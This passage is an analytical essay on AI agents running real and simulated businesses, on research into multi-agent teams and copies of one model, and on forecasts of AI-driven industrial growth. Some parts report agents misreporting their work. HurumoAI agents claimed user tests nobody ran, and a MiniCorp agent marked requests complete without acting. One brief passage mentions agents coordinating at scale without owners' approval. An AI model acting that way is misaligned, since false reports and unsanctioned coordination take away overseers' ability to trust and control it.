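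The second phase also gave Claudius colleagues. An agent called Seymour Cash became chief executive, whose job was to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive, which used the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A separate agent for custom T-shirts and other merchandise was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly distinct from Claudius's.

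People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of bad agreements. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to go through a person to buy anything. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 from seven vending machines, but specifies that these are not profits, so the figure doesn't show that such shops make money. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to outwit the agent, they found several ways to get goods for free.

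### HurumoAI

In November 2025, the American journalist Evan Ratliff described in *Wired* how he had tried to create an ordinary start-up, HurumoAI, with agents in nearly every job. Each agent had a name, a job title, an email account, a phone number and a document that served as its memory. The agents often reported progress that had not happened, such as user tests that nobody had run, and these false reports then went into their memories as facts. When Ratliff casually mentioned a company outing, the agents exchanged so many messages about it that they used up the credit that kept them running.

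The agents became more productive once Ratliff and a student helping him limited each meeting to a chosen topic, a few participants and a fixed number of turns. As at Anthropic's shop, people supplied the procedure that helped. After about three months, the agents had a working prototype of an app that wastes time on the internet for its user, though a prototype is a long way from a profitable business.

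### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put a Claude-based agent named Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees, and that the company had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The founders said they wanted to find out what an agent could handle, rather than to profit from retail.

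The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, which would leave about $250 for wages, stock and everything else.

After four months Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a *New York Times* report. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Employees had arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna told them not to worry. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

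*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, lists orders and schedule changes that no human approved beforehand, and says that Luna referred a problem with a broken checkout tool to its human board. But an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, and its people handle matters such as paying staff for a cancelled shift.

Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the agent, Luna, decided in August to fire an employee. It did so after a member of Andon Labs' staff asked it to search its own guidelines and reconsider whether the employee was right for the job. People then reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

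Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. A few weeks after it opened, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described it as a success. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026). On many days, running the language model alone cost at least as much as the café took in. The early customers may have come mainly out of curiosity.

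The days when the shop had to close are better evidence of a coordination problem than these losses. Approving a day off is usually harmless, but a manager also has to check who else is working that day. The losses do not show that agents are unable to coordinate work, since many shops run by people also fail because of high rent or goods that nobody wants. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that found no customers in Andon Market and nothing useful to buy.

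### Have any of these firms developed routines?

The agents in these firms repeat patterns of work that are routines in the broad sense, but the patterns are not evidence that the agents developed know-how of their own by working together. MiniCorp's quality engineer and supply lead passed work to each other 1,299 times, but they had little choice, because the researchers had given one agent the ability to find faulty batches and the other the power to hold them. At Anthropic's shop, people imposed the rule about checking prices and delivery dates. TaskWeave's designers decided how its agents would divide plans and look up earlier results.

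Zeng and colleagues propose calling a behaviour emergent if nobody specified it and the underlying model would not have done it anyway. The chief executive's strictness about spending meets the first condition but may fail the second, because GPT-5.6 Sol might question expenses in any company where it played the boss. The practice of rewriting titles is a better candidate, but one agent could do most of the work alone, and a routine in Nelson and Winter's sense needs several members.

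Andon Market has something like one of their truces. Employees probably learned that Luna would accept lateness, and at least one learned to remind it of things it had forgotten. If the shop relies on those reminders, part of its routine is in that employee's head. But Luna might be just as lenient with a stranger, in which case its side of the arrangement is only the model's usual behavior.

A better test would start two simulated firms from the same state, with the same model in every role, and give them different early experience, as Egidi and Narduzzo did with their card players. Both firms would then face the same series of problems, and a researcher would compare the order in which their agents acted. Suppose that one firm holds a faulty batch before checking the others in seven cases out of ten, while the other firm does so in only two. The chance that two randomly chosen cases followed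 the same order is

- 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 within the first firm,
- 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 within the second,
- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 for one case from each.

Cases from the same firm are more alike than cases from different firms, which suggests that each firm has its own way of working. If both firms had held the batch first nine times out of ten, all three figures would be 0.82, and the pattern would more likely come from the model or the problem. A real test would need far more than ten cases.

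A distinctive pattern could still belong to a single agent. To test this, the researcher could swap the two firms' quality engineers, letting each keep its notes, much as Simon proposed exchanging members of two human groups. Suppose a firm normally deals with 80 per cent of faulty batches within a week. The figure falls to 78 per cent if the researcher removes its quality engineer and then puts the same one back, and to 65 per cent if the other firm's engineer takes its place. The extra loss of 13 points would measure know-how that depends on particular colleagues. Researchers studying human teams can rarely separate this know-how from differences in talent, but here both engineers would be the same model with equally long experience.

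The researcher could repeat the exchange and also give the newcomer its predecessor's notes. If the loss disappeared, the know-how would have been in the notes, and another firm could copy it easily. Otherwise, the newcomer would need something missing from the notes, or its new colleagues would also have to adjust to the newcomer.

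## Could copies of one AI stand in for a team?

If identical agents do not build up know-how that works only with particular colleagues, a firm could fill every post with copies of one AI and skip much of the practice a human team needs. People in a team remember different things, interpret one another's messages, settle conflicts of interest, catch one another's mistakes and work in several places at once. Copies would have some of these abilities from the start but would have to develop the rest.

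### The favourable case

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagined an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. A new em has all the memories and habits of the original, but the two diverge as they have different experiences. An employer can train one em and then copy it many times. "Spurs", copies that last no longer than a working day, do most of the work. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but gives up the chance to learn from their tasks.

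Hanson expects that employers would usually copy whole teams. The members of a copied team would already know what to expect of one another, which would overcome the matching limit in a way that no human firm can. But he thinks a team's members would tend to have different sources of information and styles of thinking, and he doesn't expect them all to be copies of one person. His argument therefore supports copying a good team more than it supports building a team from copies of one good worker.

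The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies similar ideas to future AI systems that can do almost anything a human can. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines copies of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in all 30,000 of the company's middle-management posts. A central "mega-Sundar" would keep absorbing what the copies learned. The copies would exchange internal representations instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and none would put its own interests before the firm's. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. In a footnote, he considers whether agents should keep communicating in discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought can turn it into a useful insight.

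Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, point out that machines already have tacit knowledge, stored in the numerical weights that training adjusts. Copying the weights passes this knowledge to another machine without anyone explaining it. A lathe operator cannot pass on skill to a successor this way. But AI agents often keep what they learn on the job in written notes, so copying only the weights would not transfer it.

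### Who knows what, and what a message means

Copies of one AI start out knowing the same things, so at first they have no use for transactive memory, the division of memory that human teams develop. Once one copy deals with suppliers while another answers customers, they soon know different things. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of only 34 per cent overlap between agents' pictures of the world after ten interactions.

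The copies could share all their records, but they would still have to read them. If ten copies each produced 20,000 words of notes and messages a day, each would have to read 180,000 words a day from the other nine to stay fully informed. In a team of 100, each would have to read nearly two million. Beyond some size, the copies would have to rely on summaries or learn whom to ask, as people do.

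A summary can leave out something important. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express the cost as an inequality. Let C be all the information available to one agent, and M a message that it writes from C for a colleague. If P(C) and P(M) are the lowest error rates that anyone could achieve using C or M alone, then

P(C) ≤ P(M).

This is true because an agent that has C could write the message M for itself and then answer as its colleague would have. The inequality assumes that one agent can take in all of C and use it perfectly. In practice, language models overlook things in long texts, so a team that divides up the reading may do better. In a large firm, C may also be far more than one agent could read.

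Tran and Kiela tested the idea with questions that require linking several facts. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same budget of "thinking tokens", the small units of text that a model produces while reasoning. With 500 tokens, single agents answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and teams that held a debate answered 38 per cent. With 100 tokens, the debating teams led by 37 per cent to 29, but that budget was too small for either to reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. One agent could be given all the information needed for these questions, so the test is fair for puzzles but provides only weak evidence about a firm whose information arrives in many places.

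Copies of one model share a dialect because they learned what words mean from the same training. The students in Weber and Camerer's merger experiment lost time because each pair had its own name for a picture. Two copies might well choose the same name from the start. But the meaning of a phrase like "the usual supplier" depends on what the reader has been doing. A copy that buys packaging and a copy that buys chargers would think of different companies, and neither would have reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

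*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, contains the main taxonomy of such failures. According to Kim and colleagues, it identifies 14 types in three broad groups:

- Specification failures, such as a task description that leaves out what counts as finished.
- Misalignment between agents, for example when one ignores a colleague's information or, like an agent in MiniCorp, marks a request as complete without acting on it.
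- Verification failures, where nobody checks the result properly.

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) note in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* that Cemri and colleagues traced most breakdowns to specification and misalignment rather than to a lack of supervision. Clear instructions may therefore help a team of copies more than another supervisor would.

### When a team does better than one agent

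Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since overtaken by stronger ones, on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, so a team was in effect a group of copies with different instructions. In "independent" teams, the members worked separately and an aggregator joined their answers without comparing them. In "centralized" teams, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In "decentralized" teams, the members debated with one another. "Hybrid" teams had a coordinator and also let members talk directly. The researchers kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the total number of reasoning rounds.

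| Task | Success rate, one agent | Success rate, best kind of team | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

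The change averaged −0.3 per cent across all tasks and kinds of team. The financial questions suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent had to craft an object from materials, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object in three steps. A team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third had useful work to do.

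Teams also used more tokens than a single agent. Independent teams used 58 per cent more, decentralized and centralized teams nearly four times as many, and hybrid teams about six times as many.

These copies evidently had trouble coordinating despite their shared training. But the teams were new and started each task afresh, so they had no chance to develop routines as the Indian programmers or the surgical teams had. The study can't show how much practice would have helped.

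Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Stronger models pass that threshold on more tasks, so a team would be worthwhile on fewer. The threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37 per cent of the variation in results held back for testing. Two of the six task sets, software repair and the command line, also had only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

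The clearest advantage of copies is that they can work in many places at once, which success rates don't measure. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and eight of those hours are spent on separate pieces that copies can do in parallel. Ten copies would finish in 2 + 8/10 = 2.8 hours. A thousand copies would still need slightly over two hours, because the remaining steps have to be done in order. For work such as answering customers, where almost everything is separate, a thousand copies could do nearly a thousand times as much as one.

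### Five judges with the same blind spot

People in a team often notice a colleague's mistake because they have had different training or seen different things. Copies have the same training, so they may also make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of them are wrong with probability

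10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

so the panel is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If the five always err together, the panel is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and four of the judges are useless.

Real copies presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that all five give the same answer for the same reason on half the questions, and err independently on the other half. The panel is then wrong about 13 per cent of the time. Adding more copies cannot bring this below 10 per cent, because shared errors alone account for that much.

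Agreement also becomes less informative. When five independent judges are unanimous, they are wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for the half-dependent panel. So a manager who asks five copies for a second opinion could be far too confident in the result.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls this problem "pseudo-diversity" and studies it mainly by simulation. When the simulated agents debated in ordinary prose, the most efficient team size was one, whether their errors were strongly or weakly correlated. With more structured communication, the most efficient size rose to between five and ten. Liu chose how strongly the simulated agents' errors were correlated and did not measure the correlation between copies of a real model.

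In Liu's simulation of 8,000 synthetic tasks, agents that shared a common record of evidence succeeded 19.5 percentage points more often than a single agent. When Liu ran commercial models, 12 times for each arrangement, the shared record raised average quality only from 92.0 to 94.1. The single agent had succeeded every time, so there was little room to improve. These small tests neither confirm the simulated advantage nor rule it out for harder tasks.

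Adding a manager is another common way to catch mistakes. Agachan and colleagues had teams of five agents write business reports about 43 laptops. For each laptop, they got one report from a "flat" team, whose manager could only comment, and one from a "hierarchical" team, whose manager could send work back at most twice. A random mix of five different models filled the roles, so the study did not test copies of one model.

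The hierarchical teams used 51.5 per cent more tokens than the flat teams and scored slightly lower for usefulness, at 4.62 out of 5 against 4.72. Their first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports. When the manager demanded a revision, the writer typically kept 88 per cent of the draft and added hedges such as "may" and "could". Nearly every report already had the laptops' specifications right, so the manager had few checkable errors to find. Language models did the scoring, however. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report 54 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance.

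Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager with this power is worth using when it can verify something, but is a liability when it can only give an opinion. Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since a coordinator that checked the work did best on financial questions with definite answers.

A test that runs the software can catch an error that every copy would overlook. This helps explain a large success from July 2026, when Jarred Sumner used agents to port Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript. A port converts software to a new form without changing its behaviour, so the old version served as a template and existing tests could reveal where the new one differed. Sumner also supervised the work. Few tasks in an ordinary firm can be checked so completely, so the port is better evidence about converting a working product than about deciding what to make.

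### Do copies need a truce?

Copies of one model have no careers or wages to protect, which removes many of the conflicts that Nelson and Winter had in mind. But they can still have conflicting goals, even though they share the same weights. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) points out that the user or provider determines the goals in an agent system. Suppose an owner tells one copy to keep products in stock and another to preserve cash. When a supplier offers 10,000 chargers at a discount, the first will recommend buying them and the second will object. If the owner swapped their instructions, they would presumably change sides.

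This conflict is easier to settle than one between people. The owner can tell both copies how much cash a week's extra stock is worth, and neither will suspect that the new rule will lead to something worse. Copies may therefore need only clear rules for resolving disagreements rather than a truce. But the owner must first notice the conflict, and agents that kept notes on how colleagues had treated their requests might begin to bargain. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes another approach, in which agents coordinate through market-like rules and gradually develop specialized roles.

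The opposite danger is that copies cooperate too well. Patel expects a sharper conflict between AI managers who know everything about a firm and shareholders who know almost nothing. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares groups of copies to family clans, whose members cooperate closely but favour relatives over better-qualified outsiders. He argues that industrial economies suppressed strong clans to gain flexibility and specialization, and that firms would be wary of relying too heavily on any one group of copies. His argument concerns emulated people, who would have human loyalties that language models may not share. But agents can act together without their owners' approval. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found this when it investigated a case of large-scale unplanned coordination in August 2026.

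A firm could guard against favouritism and shared errors by using several different models. The agents would then have less of the shared language that makes copies attractive, and each would have to learn how the others use words and where they tend to go wrong.

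## Must an AI rebuild whole organizations to reproduce what they produce?

A team of AI copies might agree on how to divide up its work within a day and still not know how to build a car. The argument that even a very capable AI would depend on human organizations for a long time has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ability to make a complicated product lies largely in an organization's routines.
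2. A group can acquire such routines only by practising together for a long time.
3. The AI cannot use the organizations that already have them.
4. Therefore the AI cannot match their output soon.

The conclusion follows only if no other way of working would give a comparable result any sooner.

Nelson and Winter thought a firm could imitate another without copying all of it. In *Skills* they write that an imitator is "not directly concerned with creating a good likeness". It aims to make at least as much money as the original firm, and it can accept any difference that does not prevent this. An AI whose goal was to produce cars, or to make money from selling them, could accept such differences too.

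### How well the premises hold up

Routines account for much of what a factory can do, but equipment and written procedures matter too, as the second shift at the car plant showed.

The second premise is too strong when a template is available. The second shift needed a week of watching, and NUMMI came close to Toyota's productivity in about two years. Sometimes a firm can even build a person's skill into a machine. Chatterji and colleagues retell a case from 1985, when engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were designing a home bread maker that kept baking unevenly. The engineers compared X-rays of dough kneaded by the machine and by a baker, but learned nothing useful. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, then spent months as an apprentice to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and practised his way of stretching and twisting dough. After another year's work, she and the engineers had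 a machine that reproduced the motion.

Nobody who bought the machine had to repeat Tanaka's apprenticeship. But she needed a baker willing to teach her. Kneading is also an individual skill, so we can learn little from the case about know-how that consists of what colleagues expect of each other.

The third premise depends on who owns the AI and what it is for. A company with an AI system can usually buy parts, hire experienced people or acquire a firm. The company may not be able to do so if the owners of the know-how refuse to deal with it, a government forbids the sale, or people do not trust the system.

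### Two newcomers that worked differently

Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002. Its first rocket failed three times before reaching orbit in 2008. In 2017 SpaceX launched 18 rockets, while its main American rival, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, launched eight. SpaceX had made most of its parts itself instead of relying on a long chain of contractors, and it had learned to land and reuse the largest part of its rocket. It had spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing it by the agency's usual methods would have cost nearly $4 billion.

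SpaceX, however, started with experience gained elsewhere. Tom Mueller, who led the work on its engines, had designed engines at TRW, an established aerospace company. SpaceX's first engine used a type of fuel injector from TRW's work on the Apollo Moon lander, and a supplier that had worked on a NASA engine helped with the fuel pump. NASA also gave SpaceX technical advice and, in 2008, a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo.

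The Chinese company BYD began making rechargeable batteries in 1995. It could not afford the automated production lines of its Japanese rivals, so it divided the process into small steps that workers could do by hand with simple tools. In 2003 it bought a small state-owned carmaker, and in 2024 it sold about 4.3 million electric and hybrid cars, more than either Honda or Nissan sold in total. BYD makes its own batteries and many other parts. It also brought in experience from outside by buying a Japanese factory that made dies for pressing car bodies and hiring a former head of design at Audi.

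SpaceX took 15 years to overtake its rival, and BYD took about 21 to pass two large Japanese carmakers. The phone maker Xiaomi entered the car business later and could move faster because suppliers had learned in the meantime. It announced in March 2021 that it would make electric cars and delivered its first one three years later, with batteries from BYD and another Chinese firm, CATL.

Each of these companies built a large organization of its own rather than rebuilding its rivals'. They are also a biased sample, since many other rocket start-ups and Chinese carmakers failed. Their success is good evidence that a different method can work, but not that it usually does.

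### Four routes open to an AI

An AI, or a company using one, could copy an organization with its owner's help, imitate it from outside, redesign the process so that fewer people have to coordinate, or direct the people who already do the work. Computer storage is unlikely to be the main difficulty for any of these approaches, and the other two limits affect them differently.

| Route | Storage limit | Access limit | Matching limit |
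|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with the owner's help | Minor | Mostly removed, except for details nobody has noticed or can record | A new workforce must still practise together |
| Imitate from outside | Minor | Severe | The new team can choose its own signals but must learn to use them |
| Redesign for fewer people | Minor | Less need for the old know-how, but the new process needs its own experiments | Smaller, because fewer people depend on one another |
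| Direct existing workers | Minor | Eased if workers wear sensors and cooperate | Colleagues still know one another, but they and the AI must learn to work together |

An imitator may also be able to learn the trade from scratch faster than the original firm did. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades accumulating small chemical tricks. Smith suggests that American refiners could put sensors throughout their plants and give workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do. An AI would then propose many small changes, and the refiners would keep those that worked, without needing access to the Chinese plants. Smith does not cite a refinery that has tried this, and each experiment would still take as long as the chemistry requires.

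An AI redesigning an organization might have an advantage over human managers. Nelson and Winter point out that an organization can divide attention to detail among many people, but not the task of forming a coherent view of the whole. An AI might be able to consider far more of the process at once. It could also remove steps where people have to read one another's signals. In the earlier example, where each person reads a cue correctly 99 per cent of the time, cutting the team from ten to four would raise the chance that everyone gets it right from about 90 per cent to 96.

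### Directing the workers who are already there

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, expect AI-directed human labour to bring the first large gains in physical production. The title refers to self-reinforcing growth once robot factories can build more robot factories. Until robots are good enough for that, people would work with phones or other devices that let an AI see and hear what they are doing. The AI would advise each worker in real time, use the recordings to improve whole factories, and coordinate large projects.

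Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough figures:

- Workers become about 2 times as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Organizations become about 3 times as productive, because that is roughly how far the top firms exceed the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move into physical work.

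The product is 12, which they round down. They call their work a rough research note and assume that AI as capable as top human experts is plentiful. They accept that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace, and that higher productivity might reduce workers' freedom.

The threefold gain from better organization is the doubtful part, because it assumes that better planning could close the gap between average and top firms. Prices, equipment and data errors also contribute to such gaps. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for equipment by choosing a less extreme group of top firms. On a log scale, the 17 per cent gain in the Indian textile trial is only about a seventh of a threefold increase, though a tireless AI adviser might achieve much more than the consultants did. Productive firms tend to have productive workers, so multiplying the first two figures probably counts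 some of the gain twice. Also, doubling the number of manual workers doubles output only if they have enough machines and materials.

Workers might also refuse to wear the sensors or, like the cutters in Sialkot, hide what they know. Directing an existing workforce preserves its habits and mutual expectations, but also its conflicts of interest.

In the discussion under the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim objected that the estimate may be too low. Davidson and Hadshar assumed that workers' productivity follows a bell curve, but a few workers may be many times better than average. This would matter only if an AI could teach other workers what makes those few better. For example, an AI might teach a warehouse worker a shorter route, but it could not give a beginner an expert's tennis serve through spoken instructions.

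### How fast could machines replace the workforce?

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate for the next stage, in which robots do the work, on American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half that of its physical capital. If factories produced only more factories and needed no human workers, their number could double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to roughly one year, mainly because AI would run the factories better, though elsewhere in the note they write of "a few years". Davidson later acknowledged in the forum discussion that the calculation assumes the economy reinvests everything it produces. If it reinvested only a fifth, as it does today, each doubling would take five times as long.

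In the same discussion, Davidson guessed that a superintelligent system might learn ten times as much as people do from each unit it produced. He thought this would give it a single large head start, after which costs would fall along the same curve. A commenter replied that the curve itself might be steeper, since modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier builders needed many failures. Nobody has data on this. At the car plant, defects halved with every tenfold increase in output, so Davidson's guess would mean about half as many defects as a human workforce after the same number of cars. This would be a considerable gain, but the system would still have to build cars to improve.

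In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Damon Binder reaches a similar growth rate by a different method. He assumes an AI that can do any remote job and therefore control robots. Using American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from his longer series, allows production methods to change and shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months. He expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, starting from today's economy, which has few robots.

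Binder's tables list each industry's inputs, such as the amount of aluminium an aircraft maker buys, but not how anybody turns it into a wing. He assumes that the AI can already run every industry with 2017 methods, so his calculation cannot show how long the AI would take to learn them. He does consider a case in which people must still do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. But if the remaining task takes years to learn, most of those workers couldn't do it at first. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought his work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was.

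In a later Forethought podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson kept the same three stages of AI-directed labour, robots, and machines that build with atomic precision. A commenter raised a problem that better engineering would not solve. An AI might work out what it takes to make a table without asking a carpenter, but would find it much harder to learn what pay a particular person would accept for the job.

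### Slow firms and new entrants

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them. Because much of the knowledge in organizations is tacit, they think developers will have to learn from real use in each industry, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organization. An AI can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing.

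Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the economist Paul David's history of electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had hardly affected productivity statistics. Factories gained much only after owners rearranged them around production lines and changed how they organized and trained workers.

This history suggests that existing firms change slowly, but a new firm has no old factory to rearrange. Chatterji and colleagues make this point about AI, and suggest treating a firm as a network of steps that lead from inputs to a product. A firm with many successive steps finds them hard to change, and speeding up an early step may achieve little if a later one holds up the work. Redesigning the network also takes skilled people away from current production. A new firm avoids these difficulties, though established firms may have better access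 to computing power and AI suppliers. Chatterji and colleagues, one of whom also works at OpenAI, present this as a research agenda and do not test it. They also assume that AI falls short of an all-knowing planner that might make firms unnecessary.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor later added that nobody can predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone, which is a reason for caution about their own forecast too. According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Agents have improved greatly since then, but people can reasonably disagree about whether any passes this test. Smith, writing in 2026, thinks machines smarter than people have already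 arrived and that daily life has changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a delay, but so would Binder, who allows several years for firms to adopt the technology.

### An advanced chip and a piece of software

For each of the four routes, the answer depends on the product. The agents that converted Bun, a program for running JavaScript, could read every line of the old version and test the new one immediately. If a test takes ten minutes, an agent can run about 52,000 in a row in a year. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced chip factory, so a year allows only four complete trials in a row. Engineers can process many wafers at the same time and test a few steps separately, and a clever AI could choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for a wafer to reach the last step before learning that step's result.

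Copying with the owner's help is the safest way to reproduce an advanced chip, as Intel and TSMC found with their new factories, but it requires the consent of more than one company. TSMC prints its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines. Smith writes that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. He believes nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because otherwise China would have stolen it or paid former employees to explain it. He gives no source, and a lack of suitable equipment might also explain why China has not yet matched the mirrors.

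China is trying to copy the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The team was struggling to match the optics. The engineers' experience had evidently eased the access limit but not removed it.

Redesign may be more promising, because a customer who needs computing power may not need the most advanced chip. In 2025 the Chinese company Huawei introduced a system that connects 384 of its own processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the system could do more calculations per second than a leading Nvidia system with 72 processors, but used almost four times as much electricity. SemiAnalysis also believed that TSMC had made most of the chips inside Huawei's processors, which would mean that even this design relied on an experienced chip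 maker.

An AI that directed the existing staff of a chip factory could start at once and observe the whole operation. The gains might be smaller than in an ordinary workshop, since chip factories already measure and automate much of their work. The AI would also depend on the factory's owner and suppliers as long as it worked this way. With software like Bun, it could do without the original team much sooner, if the old version and its tests covered what users needed.
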